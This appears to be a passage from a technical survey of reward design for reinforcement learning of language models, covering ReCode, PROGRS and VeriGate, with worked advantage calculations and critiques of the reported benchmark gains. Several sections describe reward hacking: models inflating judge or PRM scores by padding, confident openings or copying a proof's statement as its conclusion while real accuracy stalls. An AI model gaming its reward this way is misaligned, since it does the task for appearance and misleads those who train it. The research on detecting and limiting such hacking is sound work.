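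## ReCode: process reward only for programs that pass their tests

HERO's results suggest that a hard gate discards useful information about wrong answers. In a code generation experiment, however, the model did better when failed programs received no process reward. Fan, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University first described this method in *Posterior-GRPO* (2025). They published a revised version at ACL, a language technology conference, as *ReCode* (2026), which is now the method's name. They are a different group from the Fan and colleagues who trained the medical model.

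In ReCode, the model writes out its reasoning and then a Python program. A set of test cases serves as the verifier. A separate reward model scores the reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes every test.

### A judge trained on improved and damaged reasoning

There was little data showing which of two pieces of reasoning about a program is better, so Fan and colleagues made their own from 24,000 programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct wrote reasoning for a problem, then rewrote it into an improved version and a deliberately degraded one. The improved version corrected mistakes, removed redundant steps and filled gaps. The degraded version had faults such as a misstated constraint, an irrelevant detour, a skipped key step or an early stop.

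Each problem gives three pairs: improved against original, original against degraded, and improved against degraded. The reward model learns from them with the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(s_better − s_worse),

where s is the score of a text and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the better text scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference matters. As Liu and colleagues note in their survey, this loss constrains how texts score relative to one another and needs no absolute scores. The reward model therefore learns an order, and nothing in the training data says how good a score of 0.7 is.

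The judge gives the whole reasoning text a single score between 0 and 1, so unlike a PRM, it doesn't identify which steps are bad. GRPO still assigns the same advantage to every token. ReCode therefore rewards good reasoning but doesn't solve credit assignment within a solution.

To test the judge, Fan and colleagues built LCB-RB, a benchmark of 187 pairs. Each pair contains sound reasoning behind a working program and flawed reasoning behind a broken program for the same problem. The 7-billion-parameter judge in the revised paper chose correctly 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge in the first version scored 99.8% on the mathematics part of RewardBench, an older benchmark, but only 58.3% on LCB-RB, the same as GPT-4-Turbo.

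LCB-RB also contains no pairs of programs that both pass their tests. Those are the only pairs for which the judge's scores matter in ReCode, because the test cases already separate working programs from broken ones.

### The reward and the results

The reward for a trajectory is

R = F + O + O × T,

where F is 1 if the output follows the required format, O is 1 if the program passes all its tests, and T is the judge's score. A correctly formatted program that passes, with a reasoning score of 0.4, gets 2.4. One that fails gets 1, whatever its reasoning looks like.

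Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 1,600 steps and compared it with the same model trained with only the format and outcome rewards. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 900 steps, using the judge they had trained on programming.

| Training | Code, average | Mathematics, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 24.5% |
| GRPO, format and outcome | 54.9% | 48.0% |
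| ReCode | 58.5% | 51.5% |

The first version reported 57.4% for code, with the same figures for the other two models. Either result puts the 7-billion-parameter model close to GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model that averaged 58.4%.

The lead over GRPO rests partly on small test sets. The code average gives equal weight to nine scores, three of which come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems:

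| LiveCodeBench level | GRPO | ReCode | Average length, GRPO | Average length, ReCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.5% | 68.3% | 427 tokens | 324 tokens |
| Medium | 15.1% | 20.8% | 568 tokens | 442 tokens |
| Hard | 9.7% | 9.7% | 814 tokens | 620 tokens |

These percentages fit sets of 41, 53 and 72 problems, so ReCode solved four more easy problems, three more medium ones and no more hard ones. Those seven problems account for about 1.7 points of its 3.6-point lead in the average. Across all 166 problems, a lead of seven is about 0.9 standard errors. The mathematics result also depends on a few problems. The two models tied at 83.0% on MATH-500, and most of the difference in the average comes from two extra problems on the 2024 AIME.

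ReCode's solutions were 22% to 24% shorter than GRPO's at every level, so the model didn't learn to pad its reasoning, even though the judge scored every successful attempt. That makes sense because the judge was trained to prefer text with the redundant steps removed. But brevity itself may have produced some of the gain. Giving a simple bonus to short solutions that pass would test this.

### Addition, a soft gate and a hard gate

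The most useful experiment changes only the way the judge's score enters the reward. Fan and colleagues compared three rules over the first 500 training steps, measuring performance on LiveCodeBench:

- **Direct addition:** F + O + T. Every program earns its full process score.
- **Soft gate:** F + O + P × T, where P is the share of tests the program passes.
- **Hard gate:** F + O + O × T, the rule in ReCode.

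With direct addition, the process score neared its maximum of 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on the programming problems stagnated. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though every trajectory also had a verified outcome. The soft gate consistently did worse than the hard gate. Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores for broken programs are unreliable and that the model exploits them.

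When both programs follow the format, direct addition can't rank a failing program above a passing one, however well-argued the failing one is. A passing program gets at least 1 from the tests and a failing one gets at most 1 from the judge, so the rewards can't reach the order-reversal threshold from the Stanford experiment. The benefit of the gate must therefore come from something other than preventing these reversals.

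The hard gate differs from direct addition partly in the size of the incentives. Suppose the model picks up a habit, such as opening with a confident plan, that adds 0.1 to every process score but doesn't help any program pass. Under direct addition, the habit raises the average reward by 0.1. Under the hard gate, it raises it by 0.1 times the pass rate, which is 0.025 for a model that passes a quarter of the time. The gate also increases the reward for turning a failure into a success, from 1 to 1 plus the process score.

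The gate also changes what happens inside a group. Here are four programs with made-up scores and the advantages GRPO would give them, assuming that it divides by the standard deviation:

| Program | Tests passed | Process score | Addition | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.30 | +1.32 | +1.37 | +1.73 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | +0.46 | +0.48 | −0.58 |
| C | 5 of 10 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.63 | −0.58 |
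| D | 0 of 10 | 0.20 | −1.38 | −1.22 | −0.58 |

Program A ranks first under every rule. But addition and the soft gate reinforce the broken program B because the judge scores its reasoning highly. The hard gate widens the margin between passing and failing programs and gives all failing programs the same reward.

As in the Stanford experiment, the difference is greatest when every attempt fails, because only addition then lets the judge's scores drive the update. This continues even after the model has learned to get high scores from the judge. Once almost every text scores close to 1.0, passing programs get about 2 and failing ones about 1 before the format reward. In a mixed group, GRPO turns these rewards into nearly the same advantages as the tests alone would give, so the inflated scores do little further harm there. In an all-wrong group, however, even scores as close as 0.991 and 0.994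 lead to full-size updates. All-wrong groups are therefore the most likely reason that performance stayed flat after the first 50 steps.

The result for the soft gate is harder to interpret. If the judge gave every text a score of 1, the soft gate's reward would equal the share of tests passed, which is partial credit and doesn't depend on the reasoning. Its poor result could therefore come from a weakness of partial credit, such as rewarding programs that handle only the easy cases. A run with F + O + P and no judge would test this explanation.

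### The same rule in other experiments

In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) ran a similar comparison on competition mathematics and found the same ranking. A correct answer earned 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for the quality of the reasoning, and a wrong one earned nothing. Accuracy was 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% when wrong answers could earn some reward, and 39.13% with no gate. But this is weak support, because the dataset has only 151 problems, 105 of them for training, and the percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of the remaining 46.

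In the same experiment, 34.2% of wrong solutions scored at least 3 out of 5 for their reasoning when there was no gate. Many of the problems asked for proofs, and a model could write invalid steps and then copy the statement it had to prove as its conclusion. However, a language model also judged whether each proof was correct, by comparing it with a reference solution. Such a gate is only as hard to fool as that judge, whereas ReCode runs each program on test cases.

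ReCode would reward passing programs more than failing ones even without the gate, but a gate can be necessary when the process reward has more weight. *StructReward* (2026), a method for models that reason about images, gives correctness a weight of 0.25 and agreement with reference steps a weight of 0.75. Adding the two weighted scores would give 0.675 to a wrong answer with 0.9 agreement and only 0.55 to a correct answer with 0.4 agreement. *StructReward* multiplies the agreement term by correctness, so the wrong answer gets 0 and the correct one still gets 0.55.

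### When every program passes

The gate keeps the judge's scores from affecting the reward for failing programs, but when every program in a group passes, those scores alone determine which programs get more reward. Fan and colleagues count this as an advantage because ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups. Whether they are right depends on whether small differences in the judge's scores reflect real differences in reasoning quality.

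Take a group of four passing programs with process scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Their total rewards are 2.70 to 2.73. The mean process score is 0.715 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, which gives these advantages:

| Process score | Advantage, all four pass |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | −1.34 |
| 0.71 | −0.45 |
| 0.72 | +0.45 |
| 0.73 | +1.34 |

Scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00 would give the same advantages. The first program works, yet GRPO pushes the model away from it about as strongly as if it had failed. The difference of 0.03 behind this may reflect only the judge's preference for certain wording. The Bradley–Terry loss trained the judge to rank, not to score on a scale, so there is no good reason to treat 0.03 as either large or negligible.

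In a mixed group, the same difference has little effect. If two programs pass with scores of 0.70 and 0.73 and two others fail, the passing programs get +0.98 and +1.02. The gap between them is 0.035, compared with 2.68 in the all-correct group, so the judge's scores have about 77 times as much effect when every program passes.

As training succeeds, more groups consist entirely of programs that pass their tests, and the tests no longer affect the updates from those groups. The hard gate then protects against a flawed judge only by withholding the process reward from programs that stop passing.

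The quality of the judge still matters even when only programs that pass their tests receive a process reward. When Fan and colleagues replaced their judge with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a general reward model, performance on LiveCodeBench was lower over the first 500 training steps.

A simple way to limit the amplification is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would keep the advantages in the example between −0.015 and +0.015. Tu and colleagues' formula is also useful because its process reward stops rising at a score of 4 out of 5. If every solution in a group is correct and scores 4 or 5, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so training doesn't push the model to keep polishing reasoning that is already good enough.

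### Weak tests open the gate

A hard gate lets a wrong program through if the tests miss its error. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a problem about perfect squares, the GRPO model wrote a program that didn't account for negative numbers. The program passed the basic tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, but failed the stricter tests of MBPP+. If the training tests had been as weak as the basic ones, this program would have passed the gate and received its process reward.

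The judge would have helped here, because it gave the GRPO model's reasoning 0.02 and the ReCode model's reasoning, which dealt with negative inputs from the start, 0.21. Both programs pass the basic tests, so an outcome reward would score them the same, while ReCode would give the better one a higher reward. But this works only when the judge detects the omission, and a program that exploits a gap in the tests can come with convincing reasoning.

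Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the reasoning is good. Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check the reasoning behind 33,146 programs, after excluding those where the code didn't follow the reasoning:

| Reasoning | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged flawless | 3,133 | 8,376 | 27.2% |
| Judged flawed | 5,051 | 16,586 | 23.3% |

ReCode reports a highly significant association between good reasoning and passing the tests (p = 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁵) and uses it to motivate rewarding the reasoning. But with this many programs, even a tiny association is significant, and the correlation is only about 0.04. If good reasoning were the sole cause of the difference, making all of it flawless would raise the overall pass rate from 24.7% to 27.2%. The true effect could be larger, because errors by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human reviewers on 91 of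 100 cases, would weaken the measured correlation.

The table also shows that 62% of the passing programs had reasoning that was judged flawed. The gate lets all of them through, so only the judge can give them less reward.

### Near misses earn nothing

The drawback of a hard gate is that a failed program with a sound plan and a missing import statement gets the same reward as nonsense. In Fan and colleagues' data, 73% of the programs whose reasoning GPT-4o-mini judged flawless failed their tests, so a hard gate would have withheld the process reward from all of these. That could discard a lot of useful information. But the high failure rate could also mean that GPT-4o-mini overlooks many mistakes, in which case ignoring its approval of failed programs is sensible.

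An example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how partial credit would affect a partly correct solution. Four solutions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, which give them advantages of +0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and +0.91, so the partly correct solution gets only a mild penalty. With a hard gate and no process scores, the 0.5 becomes 0, and both unsuccessful solutions get an advantage of −1.

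The gate also leaves groups in which every program fails without a training signal. ReCode scores 9.7% on the hard LiveCodeBench problems, and at that pass rate about 44% of groups of eight would contain no working program. This may be why ReCode made no gains on those problems, but seven solved problems are too few to confirm it.

*What Broke & Why* describes the same limit from practice. It trained an agent with extra rewards for good behaviour, which the agent exploited until they were made conditional on a correct answer. This gate used F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, so a meaningful fraction of attempts passed it. Where almost every attempt scores zero, it recommends fine-tuning on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. Tu and colleagues instead showed the model solutions to the earlier parts of each problem during training. These methods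 all try to produce some successes for the gate to reward, while PROGRS and *VeriGate* use process scores to learn from the failures.

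## PROGRS and VeriGate: using process scores on failed attempts

A hard gate gives all-wrong groups no training signal, and *HaPRL* (2026), a method for training visual search agents, has the same limit. Such groups can be common. *VeriGate* tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH and found that every attempt failed on 45.6% of the problems. One pass of GRPO training lowered that share only to 39.9%. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell from 82.9% to 78.2%.

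Some failed attempts are better than others, though. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a method for training software-repair agents, scores each finished attempt against a rubric, and the scores can show which failures got closer to the faulty code. Penalising every failure in full may also hold back good solutions. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) gives two examples from a small Qwen model in which the wrong solutions were partly correct and GRPO barely raised the probability of the correct ones, presumably because the penalty fell on steps that both kinds of solution shared.

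PROGRS and VeriGate, both from 2026, use a PRM to learn from these differences. PROGRS uses process scores in every group but adjusts those of wrong solutions so that their average bonus is zero. VeriGate uses the PRM only when every solution in the group is wrong.

### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps*, start with GRPO's usual outcome advantage and add a process bonus:

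advantage = outcome advantage + λ × bonus

The bonus for a correct solution is its process score, and the bonus for a wrong one is its process score minus the mean score of the group's wrong solutions. PROGRS calls this outcome-conditioned centring.

Suppose a wrong solution has a process score of 0.736 and the wrong solutions in its group average 0.643. Its bonus is 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. Here is a full group of four, with λ set to 0.5 and the other scores made up for illustration:

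| Solution | Process score | Outcome advantage | With raw scores | With centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.800 | +1.73 | +2.13 | +2.13 |
| Wrong | 0.736 | −0.58 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
| Wrong | 0.643 | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0.550 | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

Raw scores cancel roughly half or more of the penalty for being wrong. Centring the scores keeps the average penalty at −0.58 and varies it only slightly between solutions. The difference is greatest when every solution in a group is wrong, because the outcome advantages are then all zero. Raw scores would make all of these wrong solutions more likely, while centred scores would make those above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

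If a group has only one wrong solution, that solution's score equals the average for wrong solutions, so its bonus is always zero. In that case, PROGRS gives the same process reward as a hard gate.

PROGRS also avoids the amplification that affects other hybrid rewards. It normalises the outcomes, then adds the bonus without dividing by the group's standard deviation again. In the earlier group of wrong answers with scores of 0.40, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.42, GRPO turned a difference of 0.02 into advantages of −1 and +1. With λ at 0.5, PROGRS would give −0.005 and +0.005.

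The process score itself comes from a frozen version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B that predicts a range for each step's chance of success. PROGRS takes the middle prediction as the step's score, splits the solution into windows of three steps and lowers the score of any window where the steps disagree. If a window has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its score is

0.4 × μ + 0.6 × μ × exp(−2σ / μ).

The solution's process score is the average over its windows. The wrong egg solution has step scores of 0.96, 0.06 and 0.30, so μ is 0.44, σ is 0.38 and the window scores 0.22. Three steps at a steady 0.44 would score 0.44. Rezaei and colleagues call this reduction for uneven scores a coherence penalty. It is meant to stop a few high-scoring steps from hiding a bad one.

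Padding can still raise an average. If the egg solution repeats its first line three more times, and each repeat scores 0.96, it gains a second window scoring 0.96 and its overall score rises from 0.22 to 0.59. Centring doesn't prevent this, because the padded solution moves up relative to the other wrong ones.

### What centring does to the gradient

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from every trajectory's reward makes the updates less noisy without changing the expected gradient, which is the average direction in which training moves the model's weights. Centring is a similar subtraction, but it applies only to the wrong solutions in a group, so it can change the expected gradient.

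Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes solution y. Ignoring clipping, each sampled solution moves the weights in the direction ∇log π(y), which makes y more likely, by an amount proportional to its advantage. If every solution gets the same constant b, the expected effect is

b × Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b × Σ ∇π(y) = b × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. If only wrong solutions get the constant, the sum covers only those:

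b × Σ ∇π(y) over wrong y = b × ∇P(wrong).

This is the direction that makes wrong answers more likely, and it is zero only when no small change to the weights would affect accuracy.

A model with a single weight θ shows the difference. Suppose it answers correctly with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and that p is 0.25. Each unit of bonus adds 1 − p = 0.75 to the update of θ when the answer is correct and −p = −0.25 when it is wrong. Multiplied by how often each kind of answer occurs, these become +0.1875 and −0.1875. They cancel when both kinds get the same bonus, but when only wrong answers get it, θ falls and so does accuracy.

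Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, provide good experimental evidence that this part of the gradient matters. They split the training objective into one part for correct solutions and another for wrong ones, as *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also does for rewards of 1 and 0. Then they trained models on the wrong solutions alone, giving each a reward of −1. Qwen3-4B trained this way reached 94.0% on MATH, compared with 93.9% when trained with GRPO, which also uses the correct solutions. These models should not have improved systematically if a constant reward for wrong solutions had no expected effect. Zhu and colleagues explain that penalising a wrong token shifts its probability to alternatives that are already plausible under the model.

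So a raw process bonus for wrong solutions has two effects. It makes high-scoring wrong solutions more common than low-scoring ones, and it makes wrong solutions as a whole more common. Centring removes the second effect. With n wrong solutions in a group, the expected contribution that remains is

(n − 1) × ∇(average process score among wrong solutions).

This remainder can improve accuracy only indirectly, when habits that improve failed attempts also help the model reach correct answers. If the PRM scores wrong solutions inaccurately, the same term trains the model to make them more convincing.

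Raw scores can still favour correct answers overall, because correct solutions get a process bonus too. Let m_c and m_w be the average process scores of correct and wrong solutions to a problem. The advantage this bonus gives correct solutions is proportional to m_c − m_w with raw scores and to m_c with centring. Rezaei and colleagues measured an average of 0.558 for wrong solutions. If correct ones averaged 0.80, centring would increase the advantage from about 0.24 to 0.80. With raw scores, the bonus for wrong solutions would cancel most of the benefit of the bonus for correct ones.

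Centring works much like an extra outcome reward. Subtracting m_w from wrong solutions has the same expected effect as adding m_w to correct ones, since the two versions differ only by a constant for the whole group. Researchers could test this by keeping the raw scores and increasing the outcome reward by m_w. If that performed as well as PROGRS, the benefit would come from giving correctness more weight, and developers could get it without centring.

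### Is it just less noise?

Rezaei and colleagues also credit centring with reducing variance. Across wrong solutions, the variance of the process bonus fell from 0.081 to 0.020. But this is the variance of the scores, which doesn't show how noisy the gradient is. Much of the reduction comes from removing differences between prompts, which subtracting the whole group's average would also do.

They ran that comparison under the name global centring. It subtracts one mean from every solution, correct or wrong. This is a true baseline, so apart from a small change of scale it leaves the expected gradient of the raw process bonus alone. With groups of four, the results were:

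| Benchmark | Global centring | PROGRS |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| MinervaMath | 14.1% | 23.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 10.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 3.0% | 12.0% |

The extra push towards correct answers explains the ten-point lead on MATH-500 better than lower noise does, since both methods subtract an average.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Rezaei and colleagues state that PROGRS came first on all six benchmarks, but in their own figures global centring scored slightly higher on two small ones. They also tested three other ways of using the PRM with groups of four: turning its scores into rankings, rewarding each step separately, and filtering out incoherent solutions. All four alternatives scored between 60.9% and 65.7% on MATH-500, below the 68.4% for outcome rewards alone with groups of eight. The smaller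 groups may explain some of the gap, or the alternatives may have needed more tuning.

### How much PROGRS improved accuracy

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems. The outcome-only baseline was DAPO. The last two rows of the table remove one component of PROGRS at a time:

| Training | Group size | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
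|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 74.1% | 50.3% | 23.6% | 35.7% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |
| No coherence penalty | 8 | 71.8% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 33.5% |
| No centring | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 20.2% | 30.8% |

In the headline comparison, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023, while the baseline scored 69.7% and 52.0%. PROGRS used groups of eight and the baseline used groups of 16, which favors the baseline. At equal group sizes, PROGRS led by 6.5 points on MATH-500 and 10.3 on AMC 2023. The headline seven-point lead on AMC 2023 is only about three problems, and scores varied by about four to five points between runs. The MATH-500 result is more reliable because scores varied by less than one point.

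Without centring, accuracy on MATH-500 dropped by 7.1 points to slightly below the outcome-only result for the same group size, so the PRM's raw scores didn't help on that benchmark. They didn't cause a collapse either, and the uncentred version still beat both baselines on AMC and MinervaMath.

Rezaei and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking and cite longer solutions as evidence, but the lengths don't show this very clearly. Without centring, solutions grew by 10% on AIME 2025 and 2% on MATH-500, but got slightly shorter on AMC and MinervaMath. Losing part of the push towards correct answers would lower accuracy even if the model never learned to exploit the PRM.

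On MATH-500, the coherence penalty helped about as much as centring did on its own. Centring alone raised the score 3.4 points above the outcome-only result, and the penalty added another 3.1. On AMC, nearly all of the gain disappeared without the penalty. This is a bit surprising, since the penalty only marks down uneven step scores. Nobody has tested whether it helps other hybrid rewards.

The results were more mixed with a 7-billion-parameter model. PROGRS with groups of eight had the highest scores on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench. On MATH-500 it scored 81.5%, against 77.3% for the stronger baseline, which was apparently outcome-only training with groups of 16. But that baseline scored higher on AMC (66.0% against 57.0%) and slightly higher on both AIME sets. With groups of four, PROGRS scored only 70.9% on MATH-500, below the 74.1% it reached with the much smaller model. Either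 something other than the reward went wrong in that run, or the method is less stable than the small-model results suggest.

Smaller groups don't necessarily mean that PROGRS needs less compute, because a 7-billion-parameter PRM has to score every solution the 1.5-billion-parameter model generates. The comparison by group size leaves out this scoring, which Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge can substantially increase the compute needed for training.

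PROGRS centres only wrong solutions, so when every solution in a group is correct, they all get a positive advantage and training reinforces all of them. Zhu and colleagues found that training only on correct solutions made a model's answers less varied. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B model did better than the untrained model with one attempt per problem but worse with more than eight. PROGRS still penalises wrong answers in other groups, so the effect should be milder. It didn't appear in Rezaei and colleagues' tests, where PROGRS kept its lead with up to ten attempts.

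### VeriGate: a PRM only for all-wrong groups

VeriGate takes its reward from the PRM only when all the solutions in a group are wrong, which is the case where a hard gate switches the PRM off. If a group contains both correct and wrong solutions, training is ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward. If all are correct, there is no reward-driven update, because the model can already solve the problem.

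| Group | Hard gate | PROGRS | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | No update | Centred process scores | Process scores of later steps |
| Mixed | Outcome, plus process scores of correct solutions | Outcome, plus process scores of all solutions | Outcome only |
| All correct | Process scores | Process scores | No update |

As a result, a wrong solution that the PRM scores highly can never reduce the credit given to a correct one in its group. The PRM's influence also shrinks as the model improves, because fewer groups are all wrong, whereas under a hard gate its influence grows because more groups are all correct.

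But VeriGate relies on the PRM for the problems where the PRM is probably least reliable. *VeriGate* compares PRM scores with correctness on three datasets. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder OlympiadBench and DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. The comparison doesn't show how well the PRM ranks wrong solutions against one another, which is the only thing VeriGate uses it for.

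In an all-wrong group, VeriGate values each step by summing the process scores of that step and all later steps in the solution. It includes the later scores because a step that looks good may lead nowhere, and an uncertain one may make good reasoning possible later. VeriGate then subtracts the mean of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. Every token in a step gets that step's normalized sum as its advantage.

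This is the kind of sum that the PURE researchers blamed for collapse, and it can rank a worse failure first. Take a group of two wrong solutions, one with three steps scored 0.9 each and the other with six steps scored 0.6 each. The sums have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.95:

| Step | Three steps at 0.9: sum | Advantage | Six steps at 0.6: sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
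| 1 | 2.7 | +0.74 | 3.6 | +1.69 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.21 | 3.0 | +1.05 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −1.16 | 2.4 | +0.42 |
| 4 | | | 1.8 | −0.21 |
| 5 | | | 1.2 | −0.84 |
| 6 | | | 0.6 | −1.48 |

The first step of the longer, weaker solution gains more than twice as much as the first step of the better one. The third step of the better solution gets a penalty despite its score of 0.9, only because no steps follow it. When all the scores are positive, the sum depends heavily on how many steps remain, so VeriGate tends to reward early steps and penalise late ones.

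*DeepSeekMath* reverses the order, normalising the step scores before adding them up. In this example, the mean step score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so each 0.9 becomes +1.41 and each 0.6 becomes −0.71. The first step then gets +4.24 in the better solution and −4.24 in the other. Padding a solution with weak steps no longer earns a reward, because below-average steps now lower the total, but adding above-average steps can still raise it.

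Two features of the VeriGate experiments probably limited the damage from this flaw. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could write no more than 512 tokens per solution during training, which left little room for padding. It also trained on mixed groups, where only correct answers receive any reward, and this could weaken habits learned from all-wrong groups.

### What the invariance proof covers

*VeriGate* includes a proof that is meant to show why its rewards are harder to hack. Let c be the sum assigned to a step. Suppose the model learns a trick that changes every such sum in the group to

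c′ = a × c + b,

with the same positive a and the same b throughout. The mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation becomes a × standard deviation, so the new advantage is

(a × c + b − a × mean − b) / (a × standard deviation) = (c − mean) / (standard deviation).

This is the same as before, and the trick earns nothing.

The proof is correct, but it covers only changes that affect every sum in a group equally. Most tricks first appear in only some solutions. If one of eight wrong solutions opens with a confident plan that the PRM scores highly, its sums rise relative to those of the other seven, and training reinforces the plan. The protection applies only once every solution uses the trick, and by then the model has already learned it.

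The proof doesn't cover every uniform change to the PRM's step scores. Suppose a style of writing adds 0.1 to the score of every step in the group. The first step's sum rises by 0.3 in the three-step solution but by 0.6 in the six-step one, because the 0.1 counts once for each remaining step. Their advantages change from +0.74 to +0.63 and from +1.69 to +1.72, respectively. A style that raises all scores equally therefore increases the reward for length. Multiplying every step score by the same number, however, leaves the advantages unchanged.

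The proof also distinguishes VeriGate from ordinary GRPO less than it seems to, since GRPO cancels uniform shifts and rescalings of a whole-solution reward too. If the team's PRM-only baseline used GRPO's standard normalisation, it had this protection and the model still hacked the reward. The gate more likely explains VeriGate's stability, and the ablations support that.

### Accuracy with and without the gate

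The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of eight, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B for the process scores. The PRM-only baseline multiplies a solution's step scores into one reward and uses no verifier. The last column is the average of six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 15.1% | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 71.8% | 44.4% | 15.7% | 26.6% |
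| PRM only | 31.2% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 10.0% |
| PRM only in all-wrong groups, GRPO elsewhere | 71.0% | 39.6% | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 67.7% | 34.0% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without adding later steps | 70.9% | 38.4% | 21.7% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% | 27.8% |

The gate makes by far the biggest difference. Adding it to the simple PRM-only reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 31.2% to 71.0%, and the average from 10.0% to 26.7%. With the gate in place, VeriGate's more elaborate step rewards added only 1.1 points to the average. They mattered much more without the gate, where training with them reached 67.7% on GSM8K and training with the product of step scores collapsed. That suggests step-level advantages are harder to exploit than one score for the whole solution, though the invariance proof doesn't explain why.

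*VeriGate* reports an overall improvement of about 20%. This is an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from AMC, where accuracy rose by 84% from a low starting value. VeriGate's average accuracy is 3.0 percentage points above GRPO's, with a gain of only one point on GSM8K. It is 1.2 points above Dr. GRPO's, though Dr. GRPO did better on MATH-500 without any PRM. The AMC percentages fit a set of 83 problems, so VeriGate solved about ten more than GRPO, a difference of roughly two standard errors.

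With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller still. The average rose from 42.0% to 43.6%, and scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench improved by less than a point. The reported 12% improvement depends heavily on AIME, where solving three problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain and contributes about eight of the twelve percentage points.

The PRM-only reward hardly hurt the larger model, which averaged 40.9%. This run trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have kept the model from changing enough to exploit the PRM. The choice of PRM also mattered. The PRM-only model scored 14.2% on MATH-500 when trained with the Qwen PRM and 36.2% when trained with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which the team describes as the weaker of the two.

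The VeriGate team also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model that Rezaei and colleagues used for PROGRS. VeriGate scored 70.0% on MATH-500, 26.0% on MinervaMath and 23.3% on AIME 2024, while PROGRS scored 74.9%, 22.1% and 12.0% on the same benchmarks. The two teams sampled answers differently, so these figures don't establish which method is better.

### Training on problems the model could not solve

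Another experiment isolates the problems that VeriGate is meant to help with. The team first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO for one pass, then collected the 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed. They trained new models on these problems alone. The averages over the six benchmarks were:

| Training on unsolved MATH problems | Average |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 14.9% |
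| PRM only | 23.4% |
| VeriGate | 24.7% |

Process scores clearly helped when almost no attempt was correct. VeriGate scored nearly ten points higher than GRPO, and even the PRM-only model did well, though it had averaged only 10.0% after training on the ordinary mix of problems. This seems to conflict with the idea that process scores do the most harm where successes are rare, although differences in the length of training could explain it.

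Process scores had a much smaller advantage in a smaller test that used 280 unsolved GSM8K problems, where GRPO averaged 21.8%, the PRM alone 22.2% and VeriGate 23.9%.

These averages measure accuracy on other problems. *VeriGate* also claims that its method helps the model solve previously unsolved training problems sooner, but the evidence for that is weaker. According to its caption, the plot cited for this claim shows the share of responses above various PRM scores, not the share of problems that remain unsolved. The paper also reports that verifier rewards on the unsolved MATH and GSM8K problems stayed close to zero for every method, including VeriGate. The process scores may have taught general skills that helped on easier problems without making the hardest ones solvable.

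### A second PRM as a check

To find out whether VeriGate had improved the reasoning or only pleased its PRM, the team scored the trained models' solutions with a PRM that had played no part in training:

| Training | Qwen PRM (used in training) | Math-Shepherd PRM (not used) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

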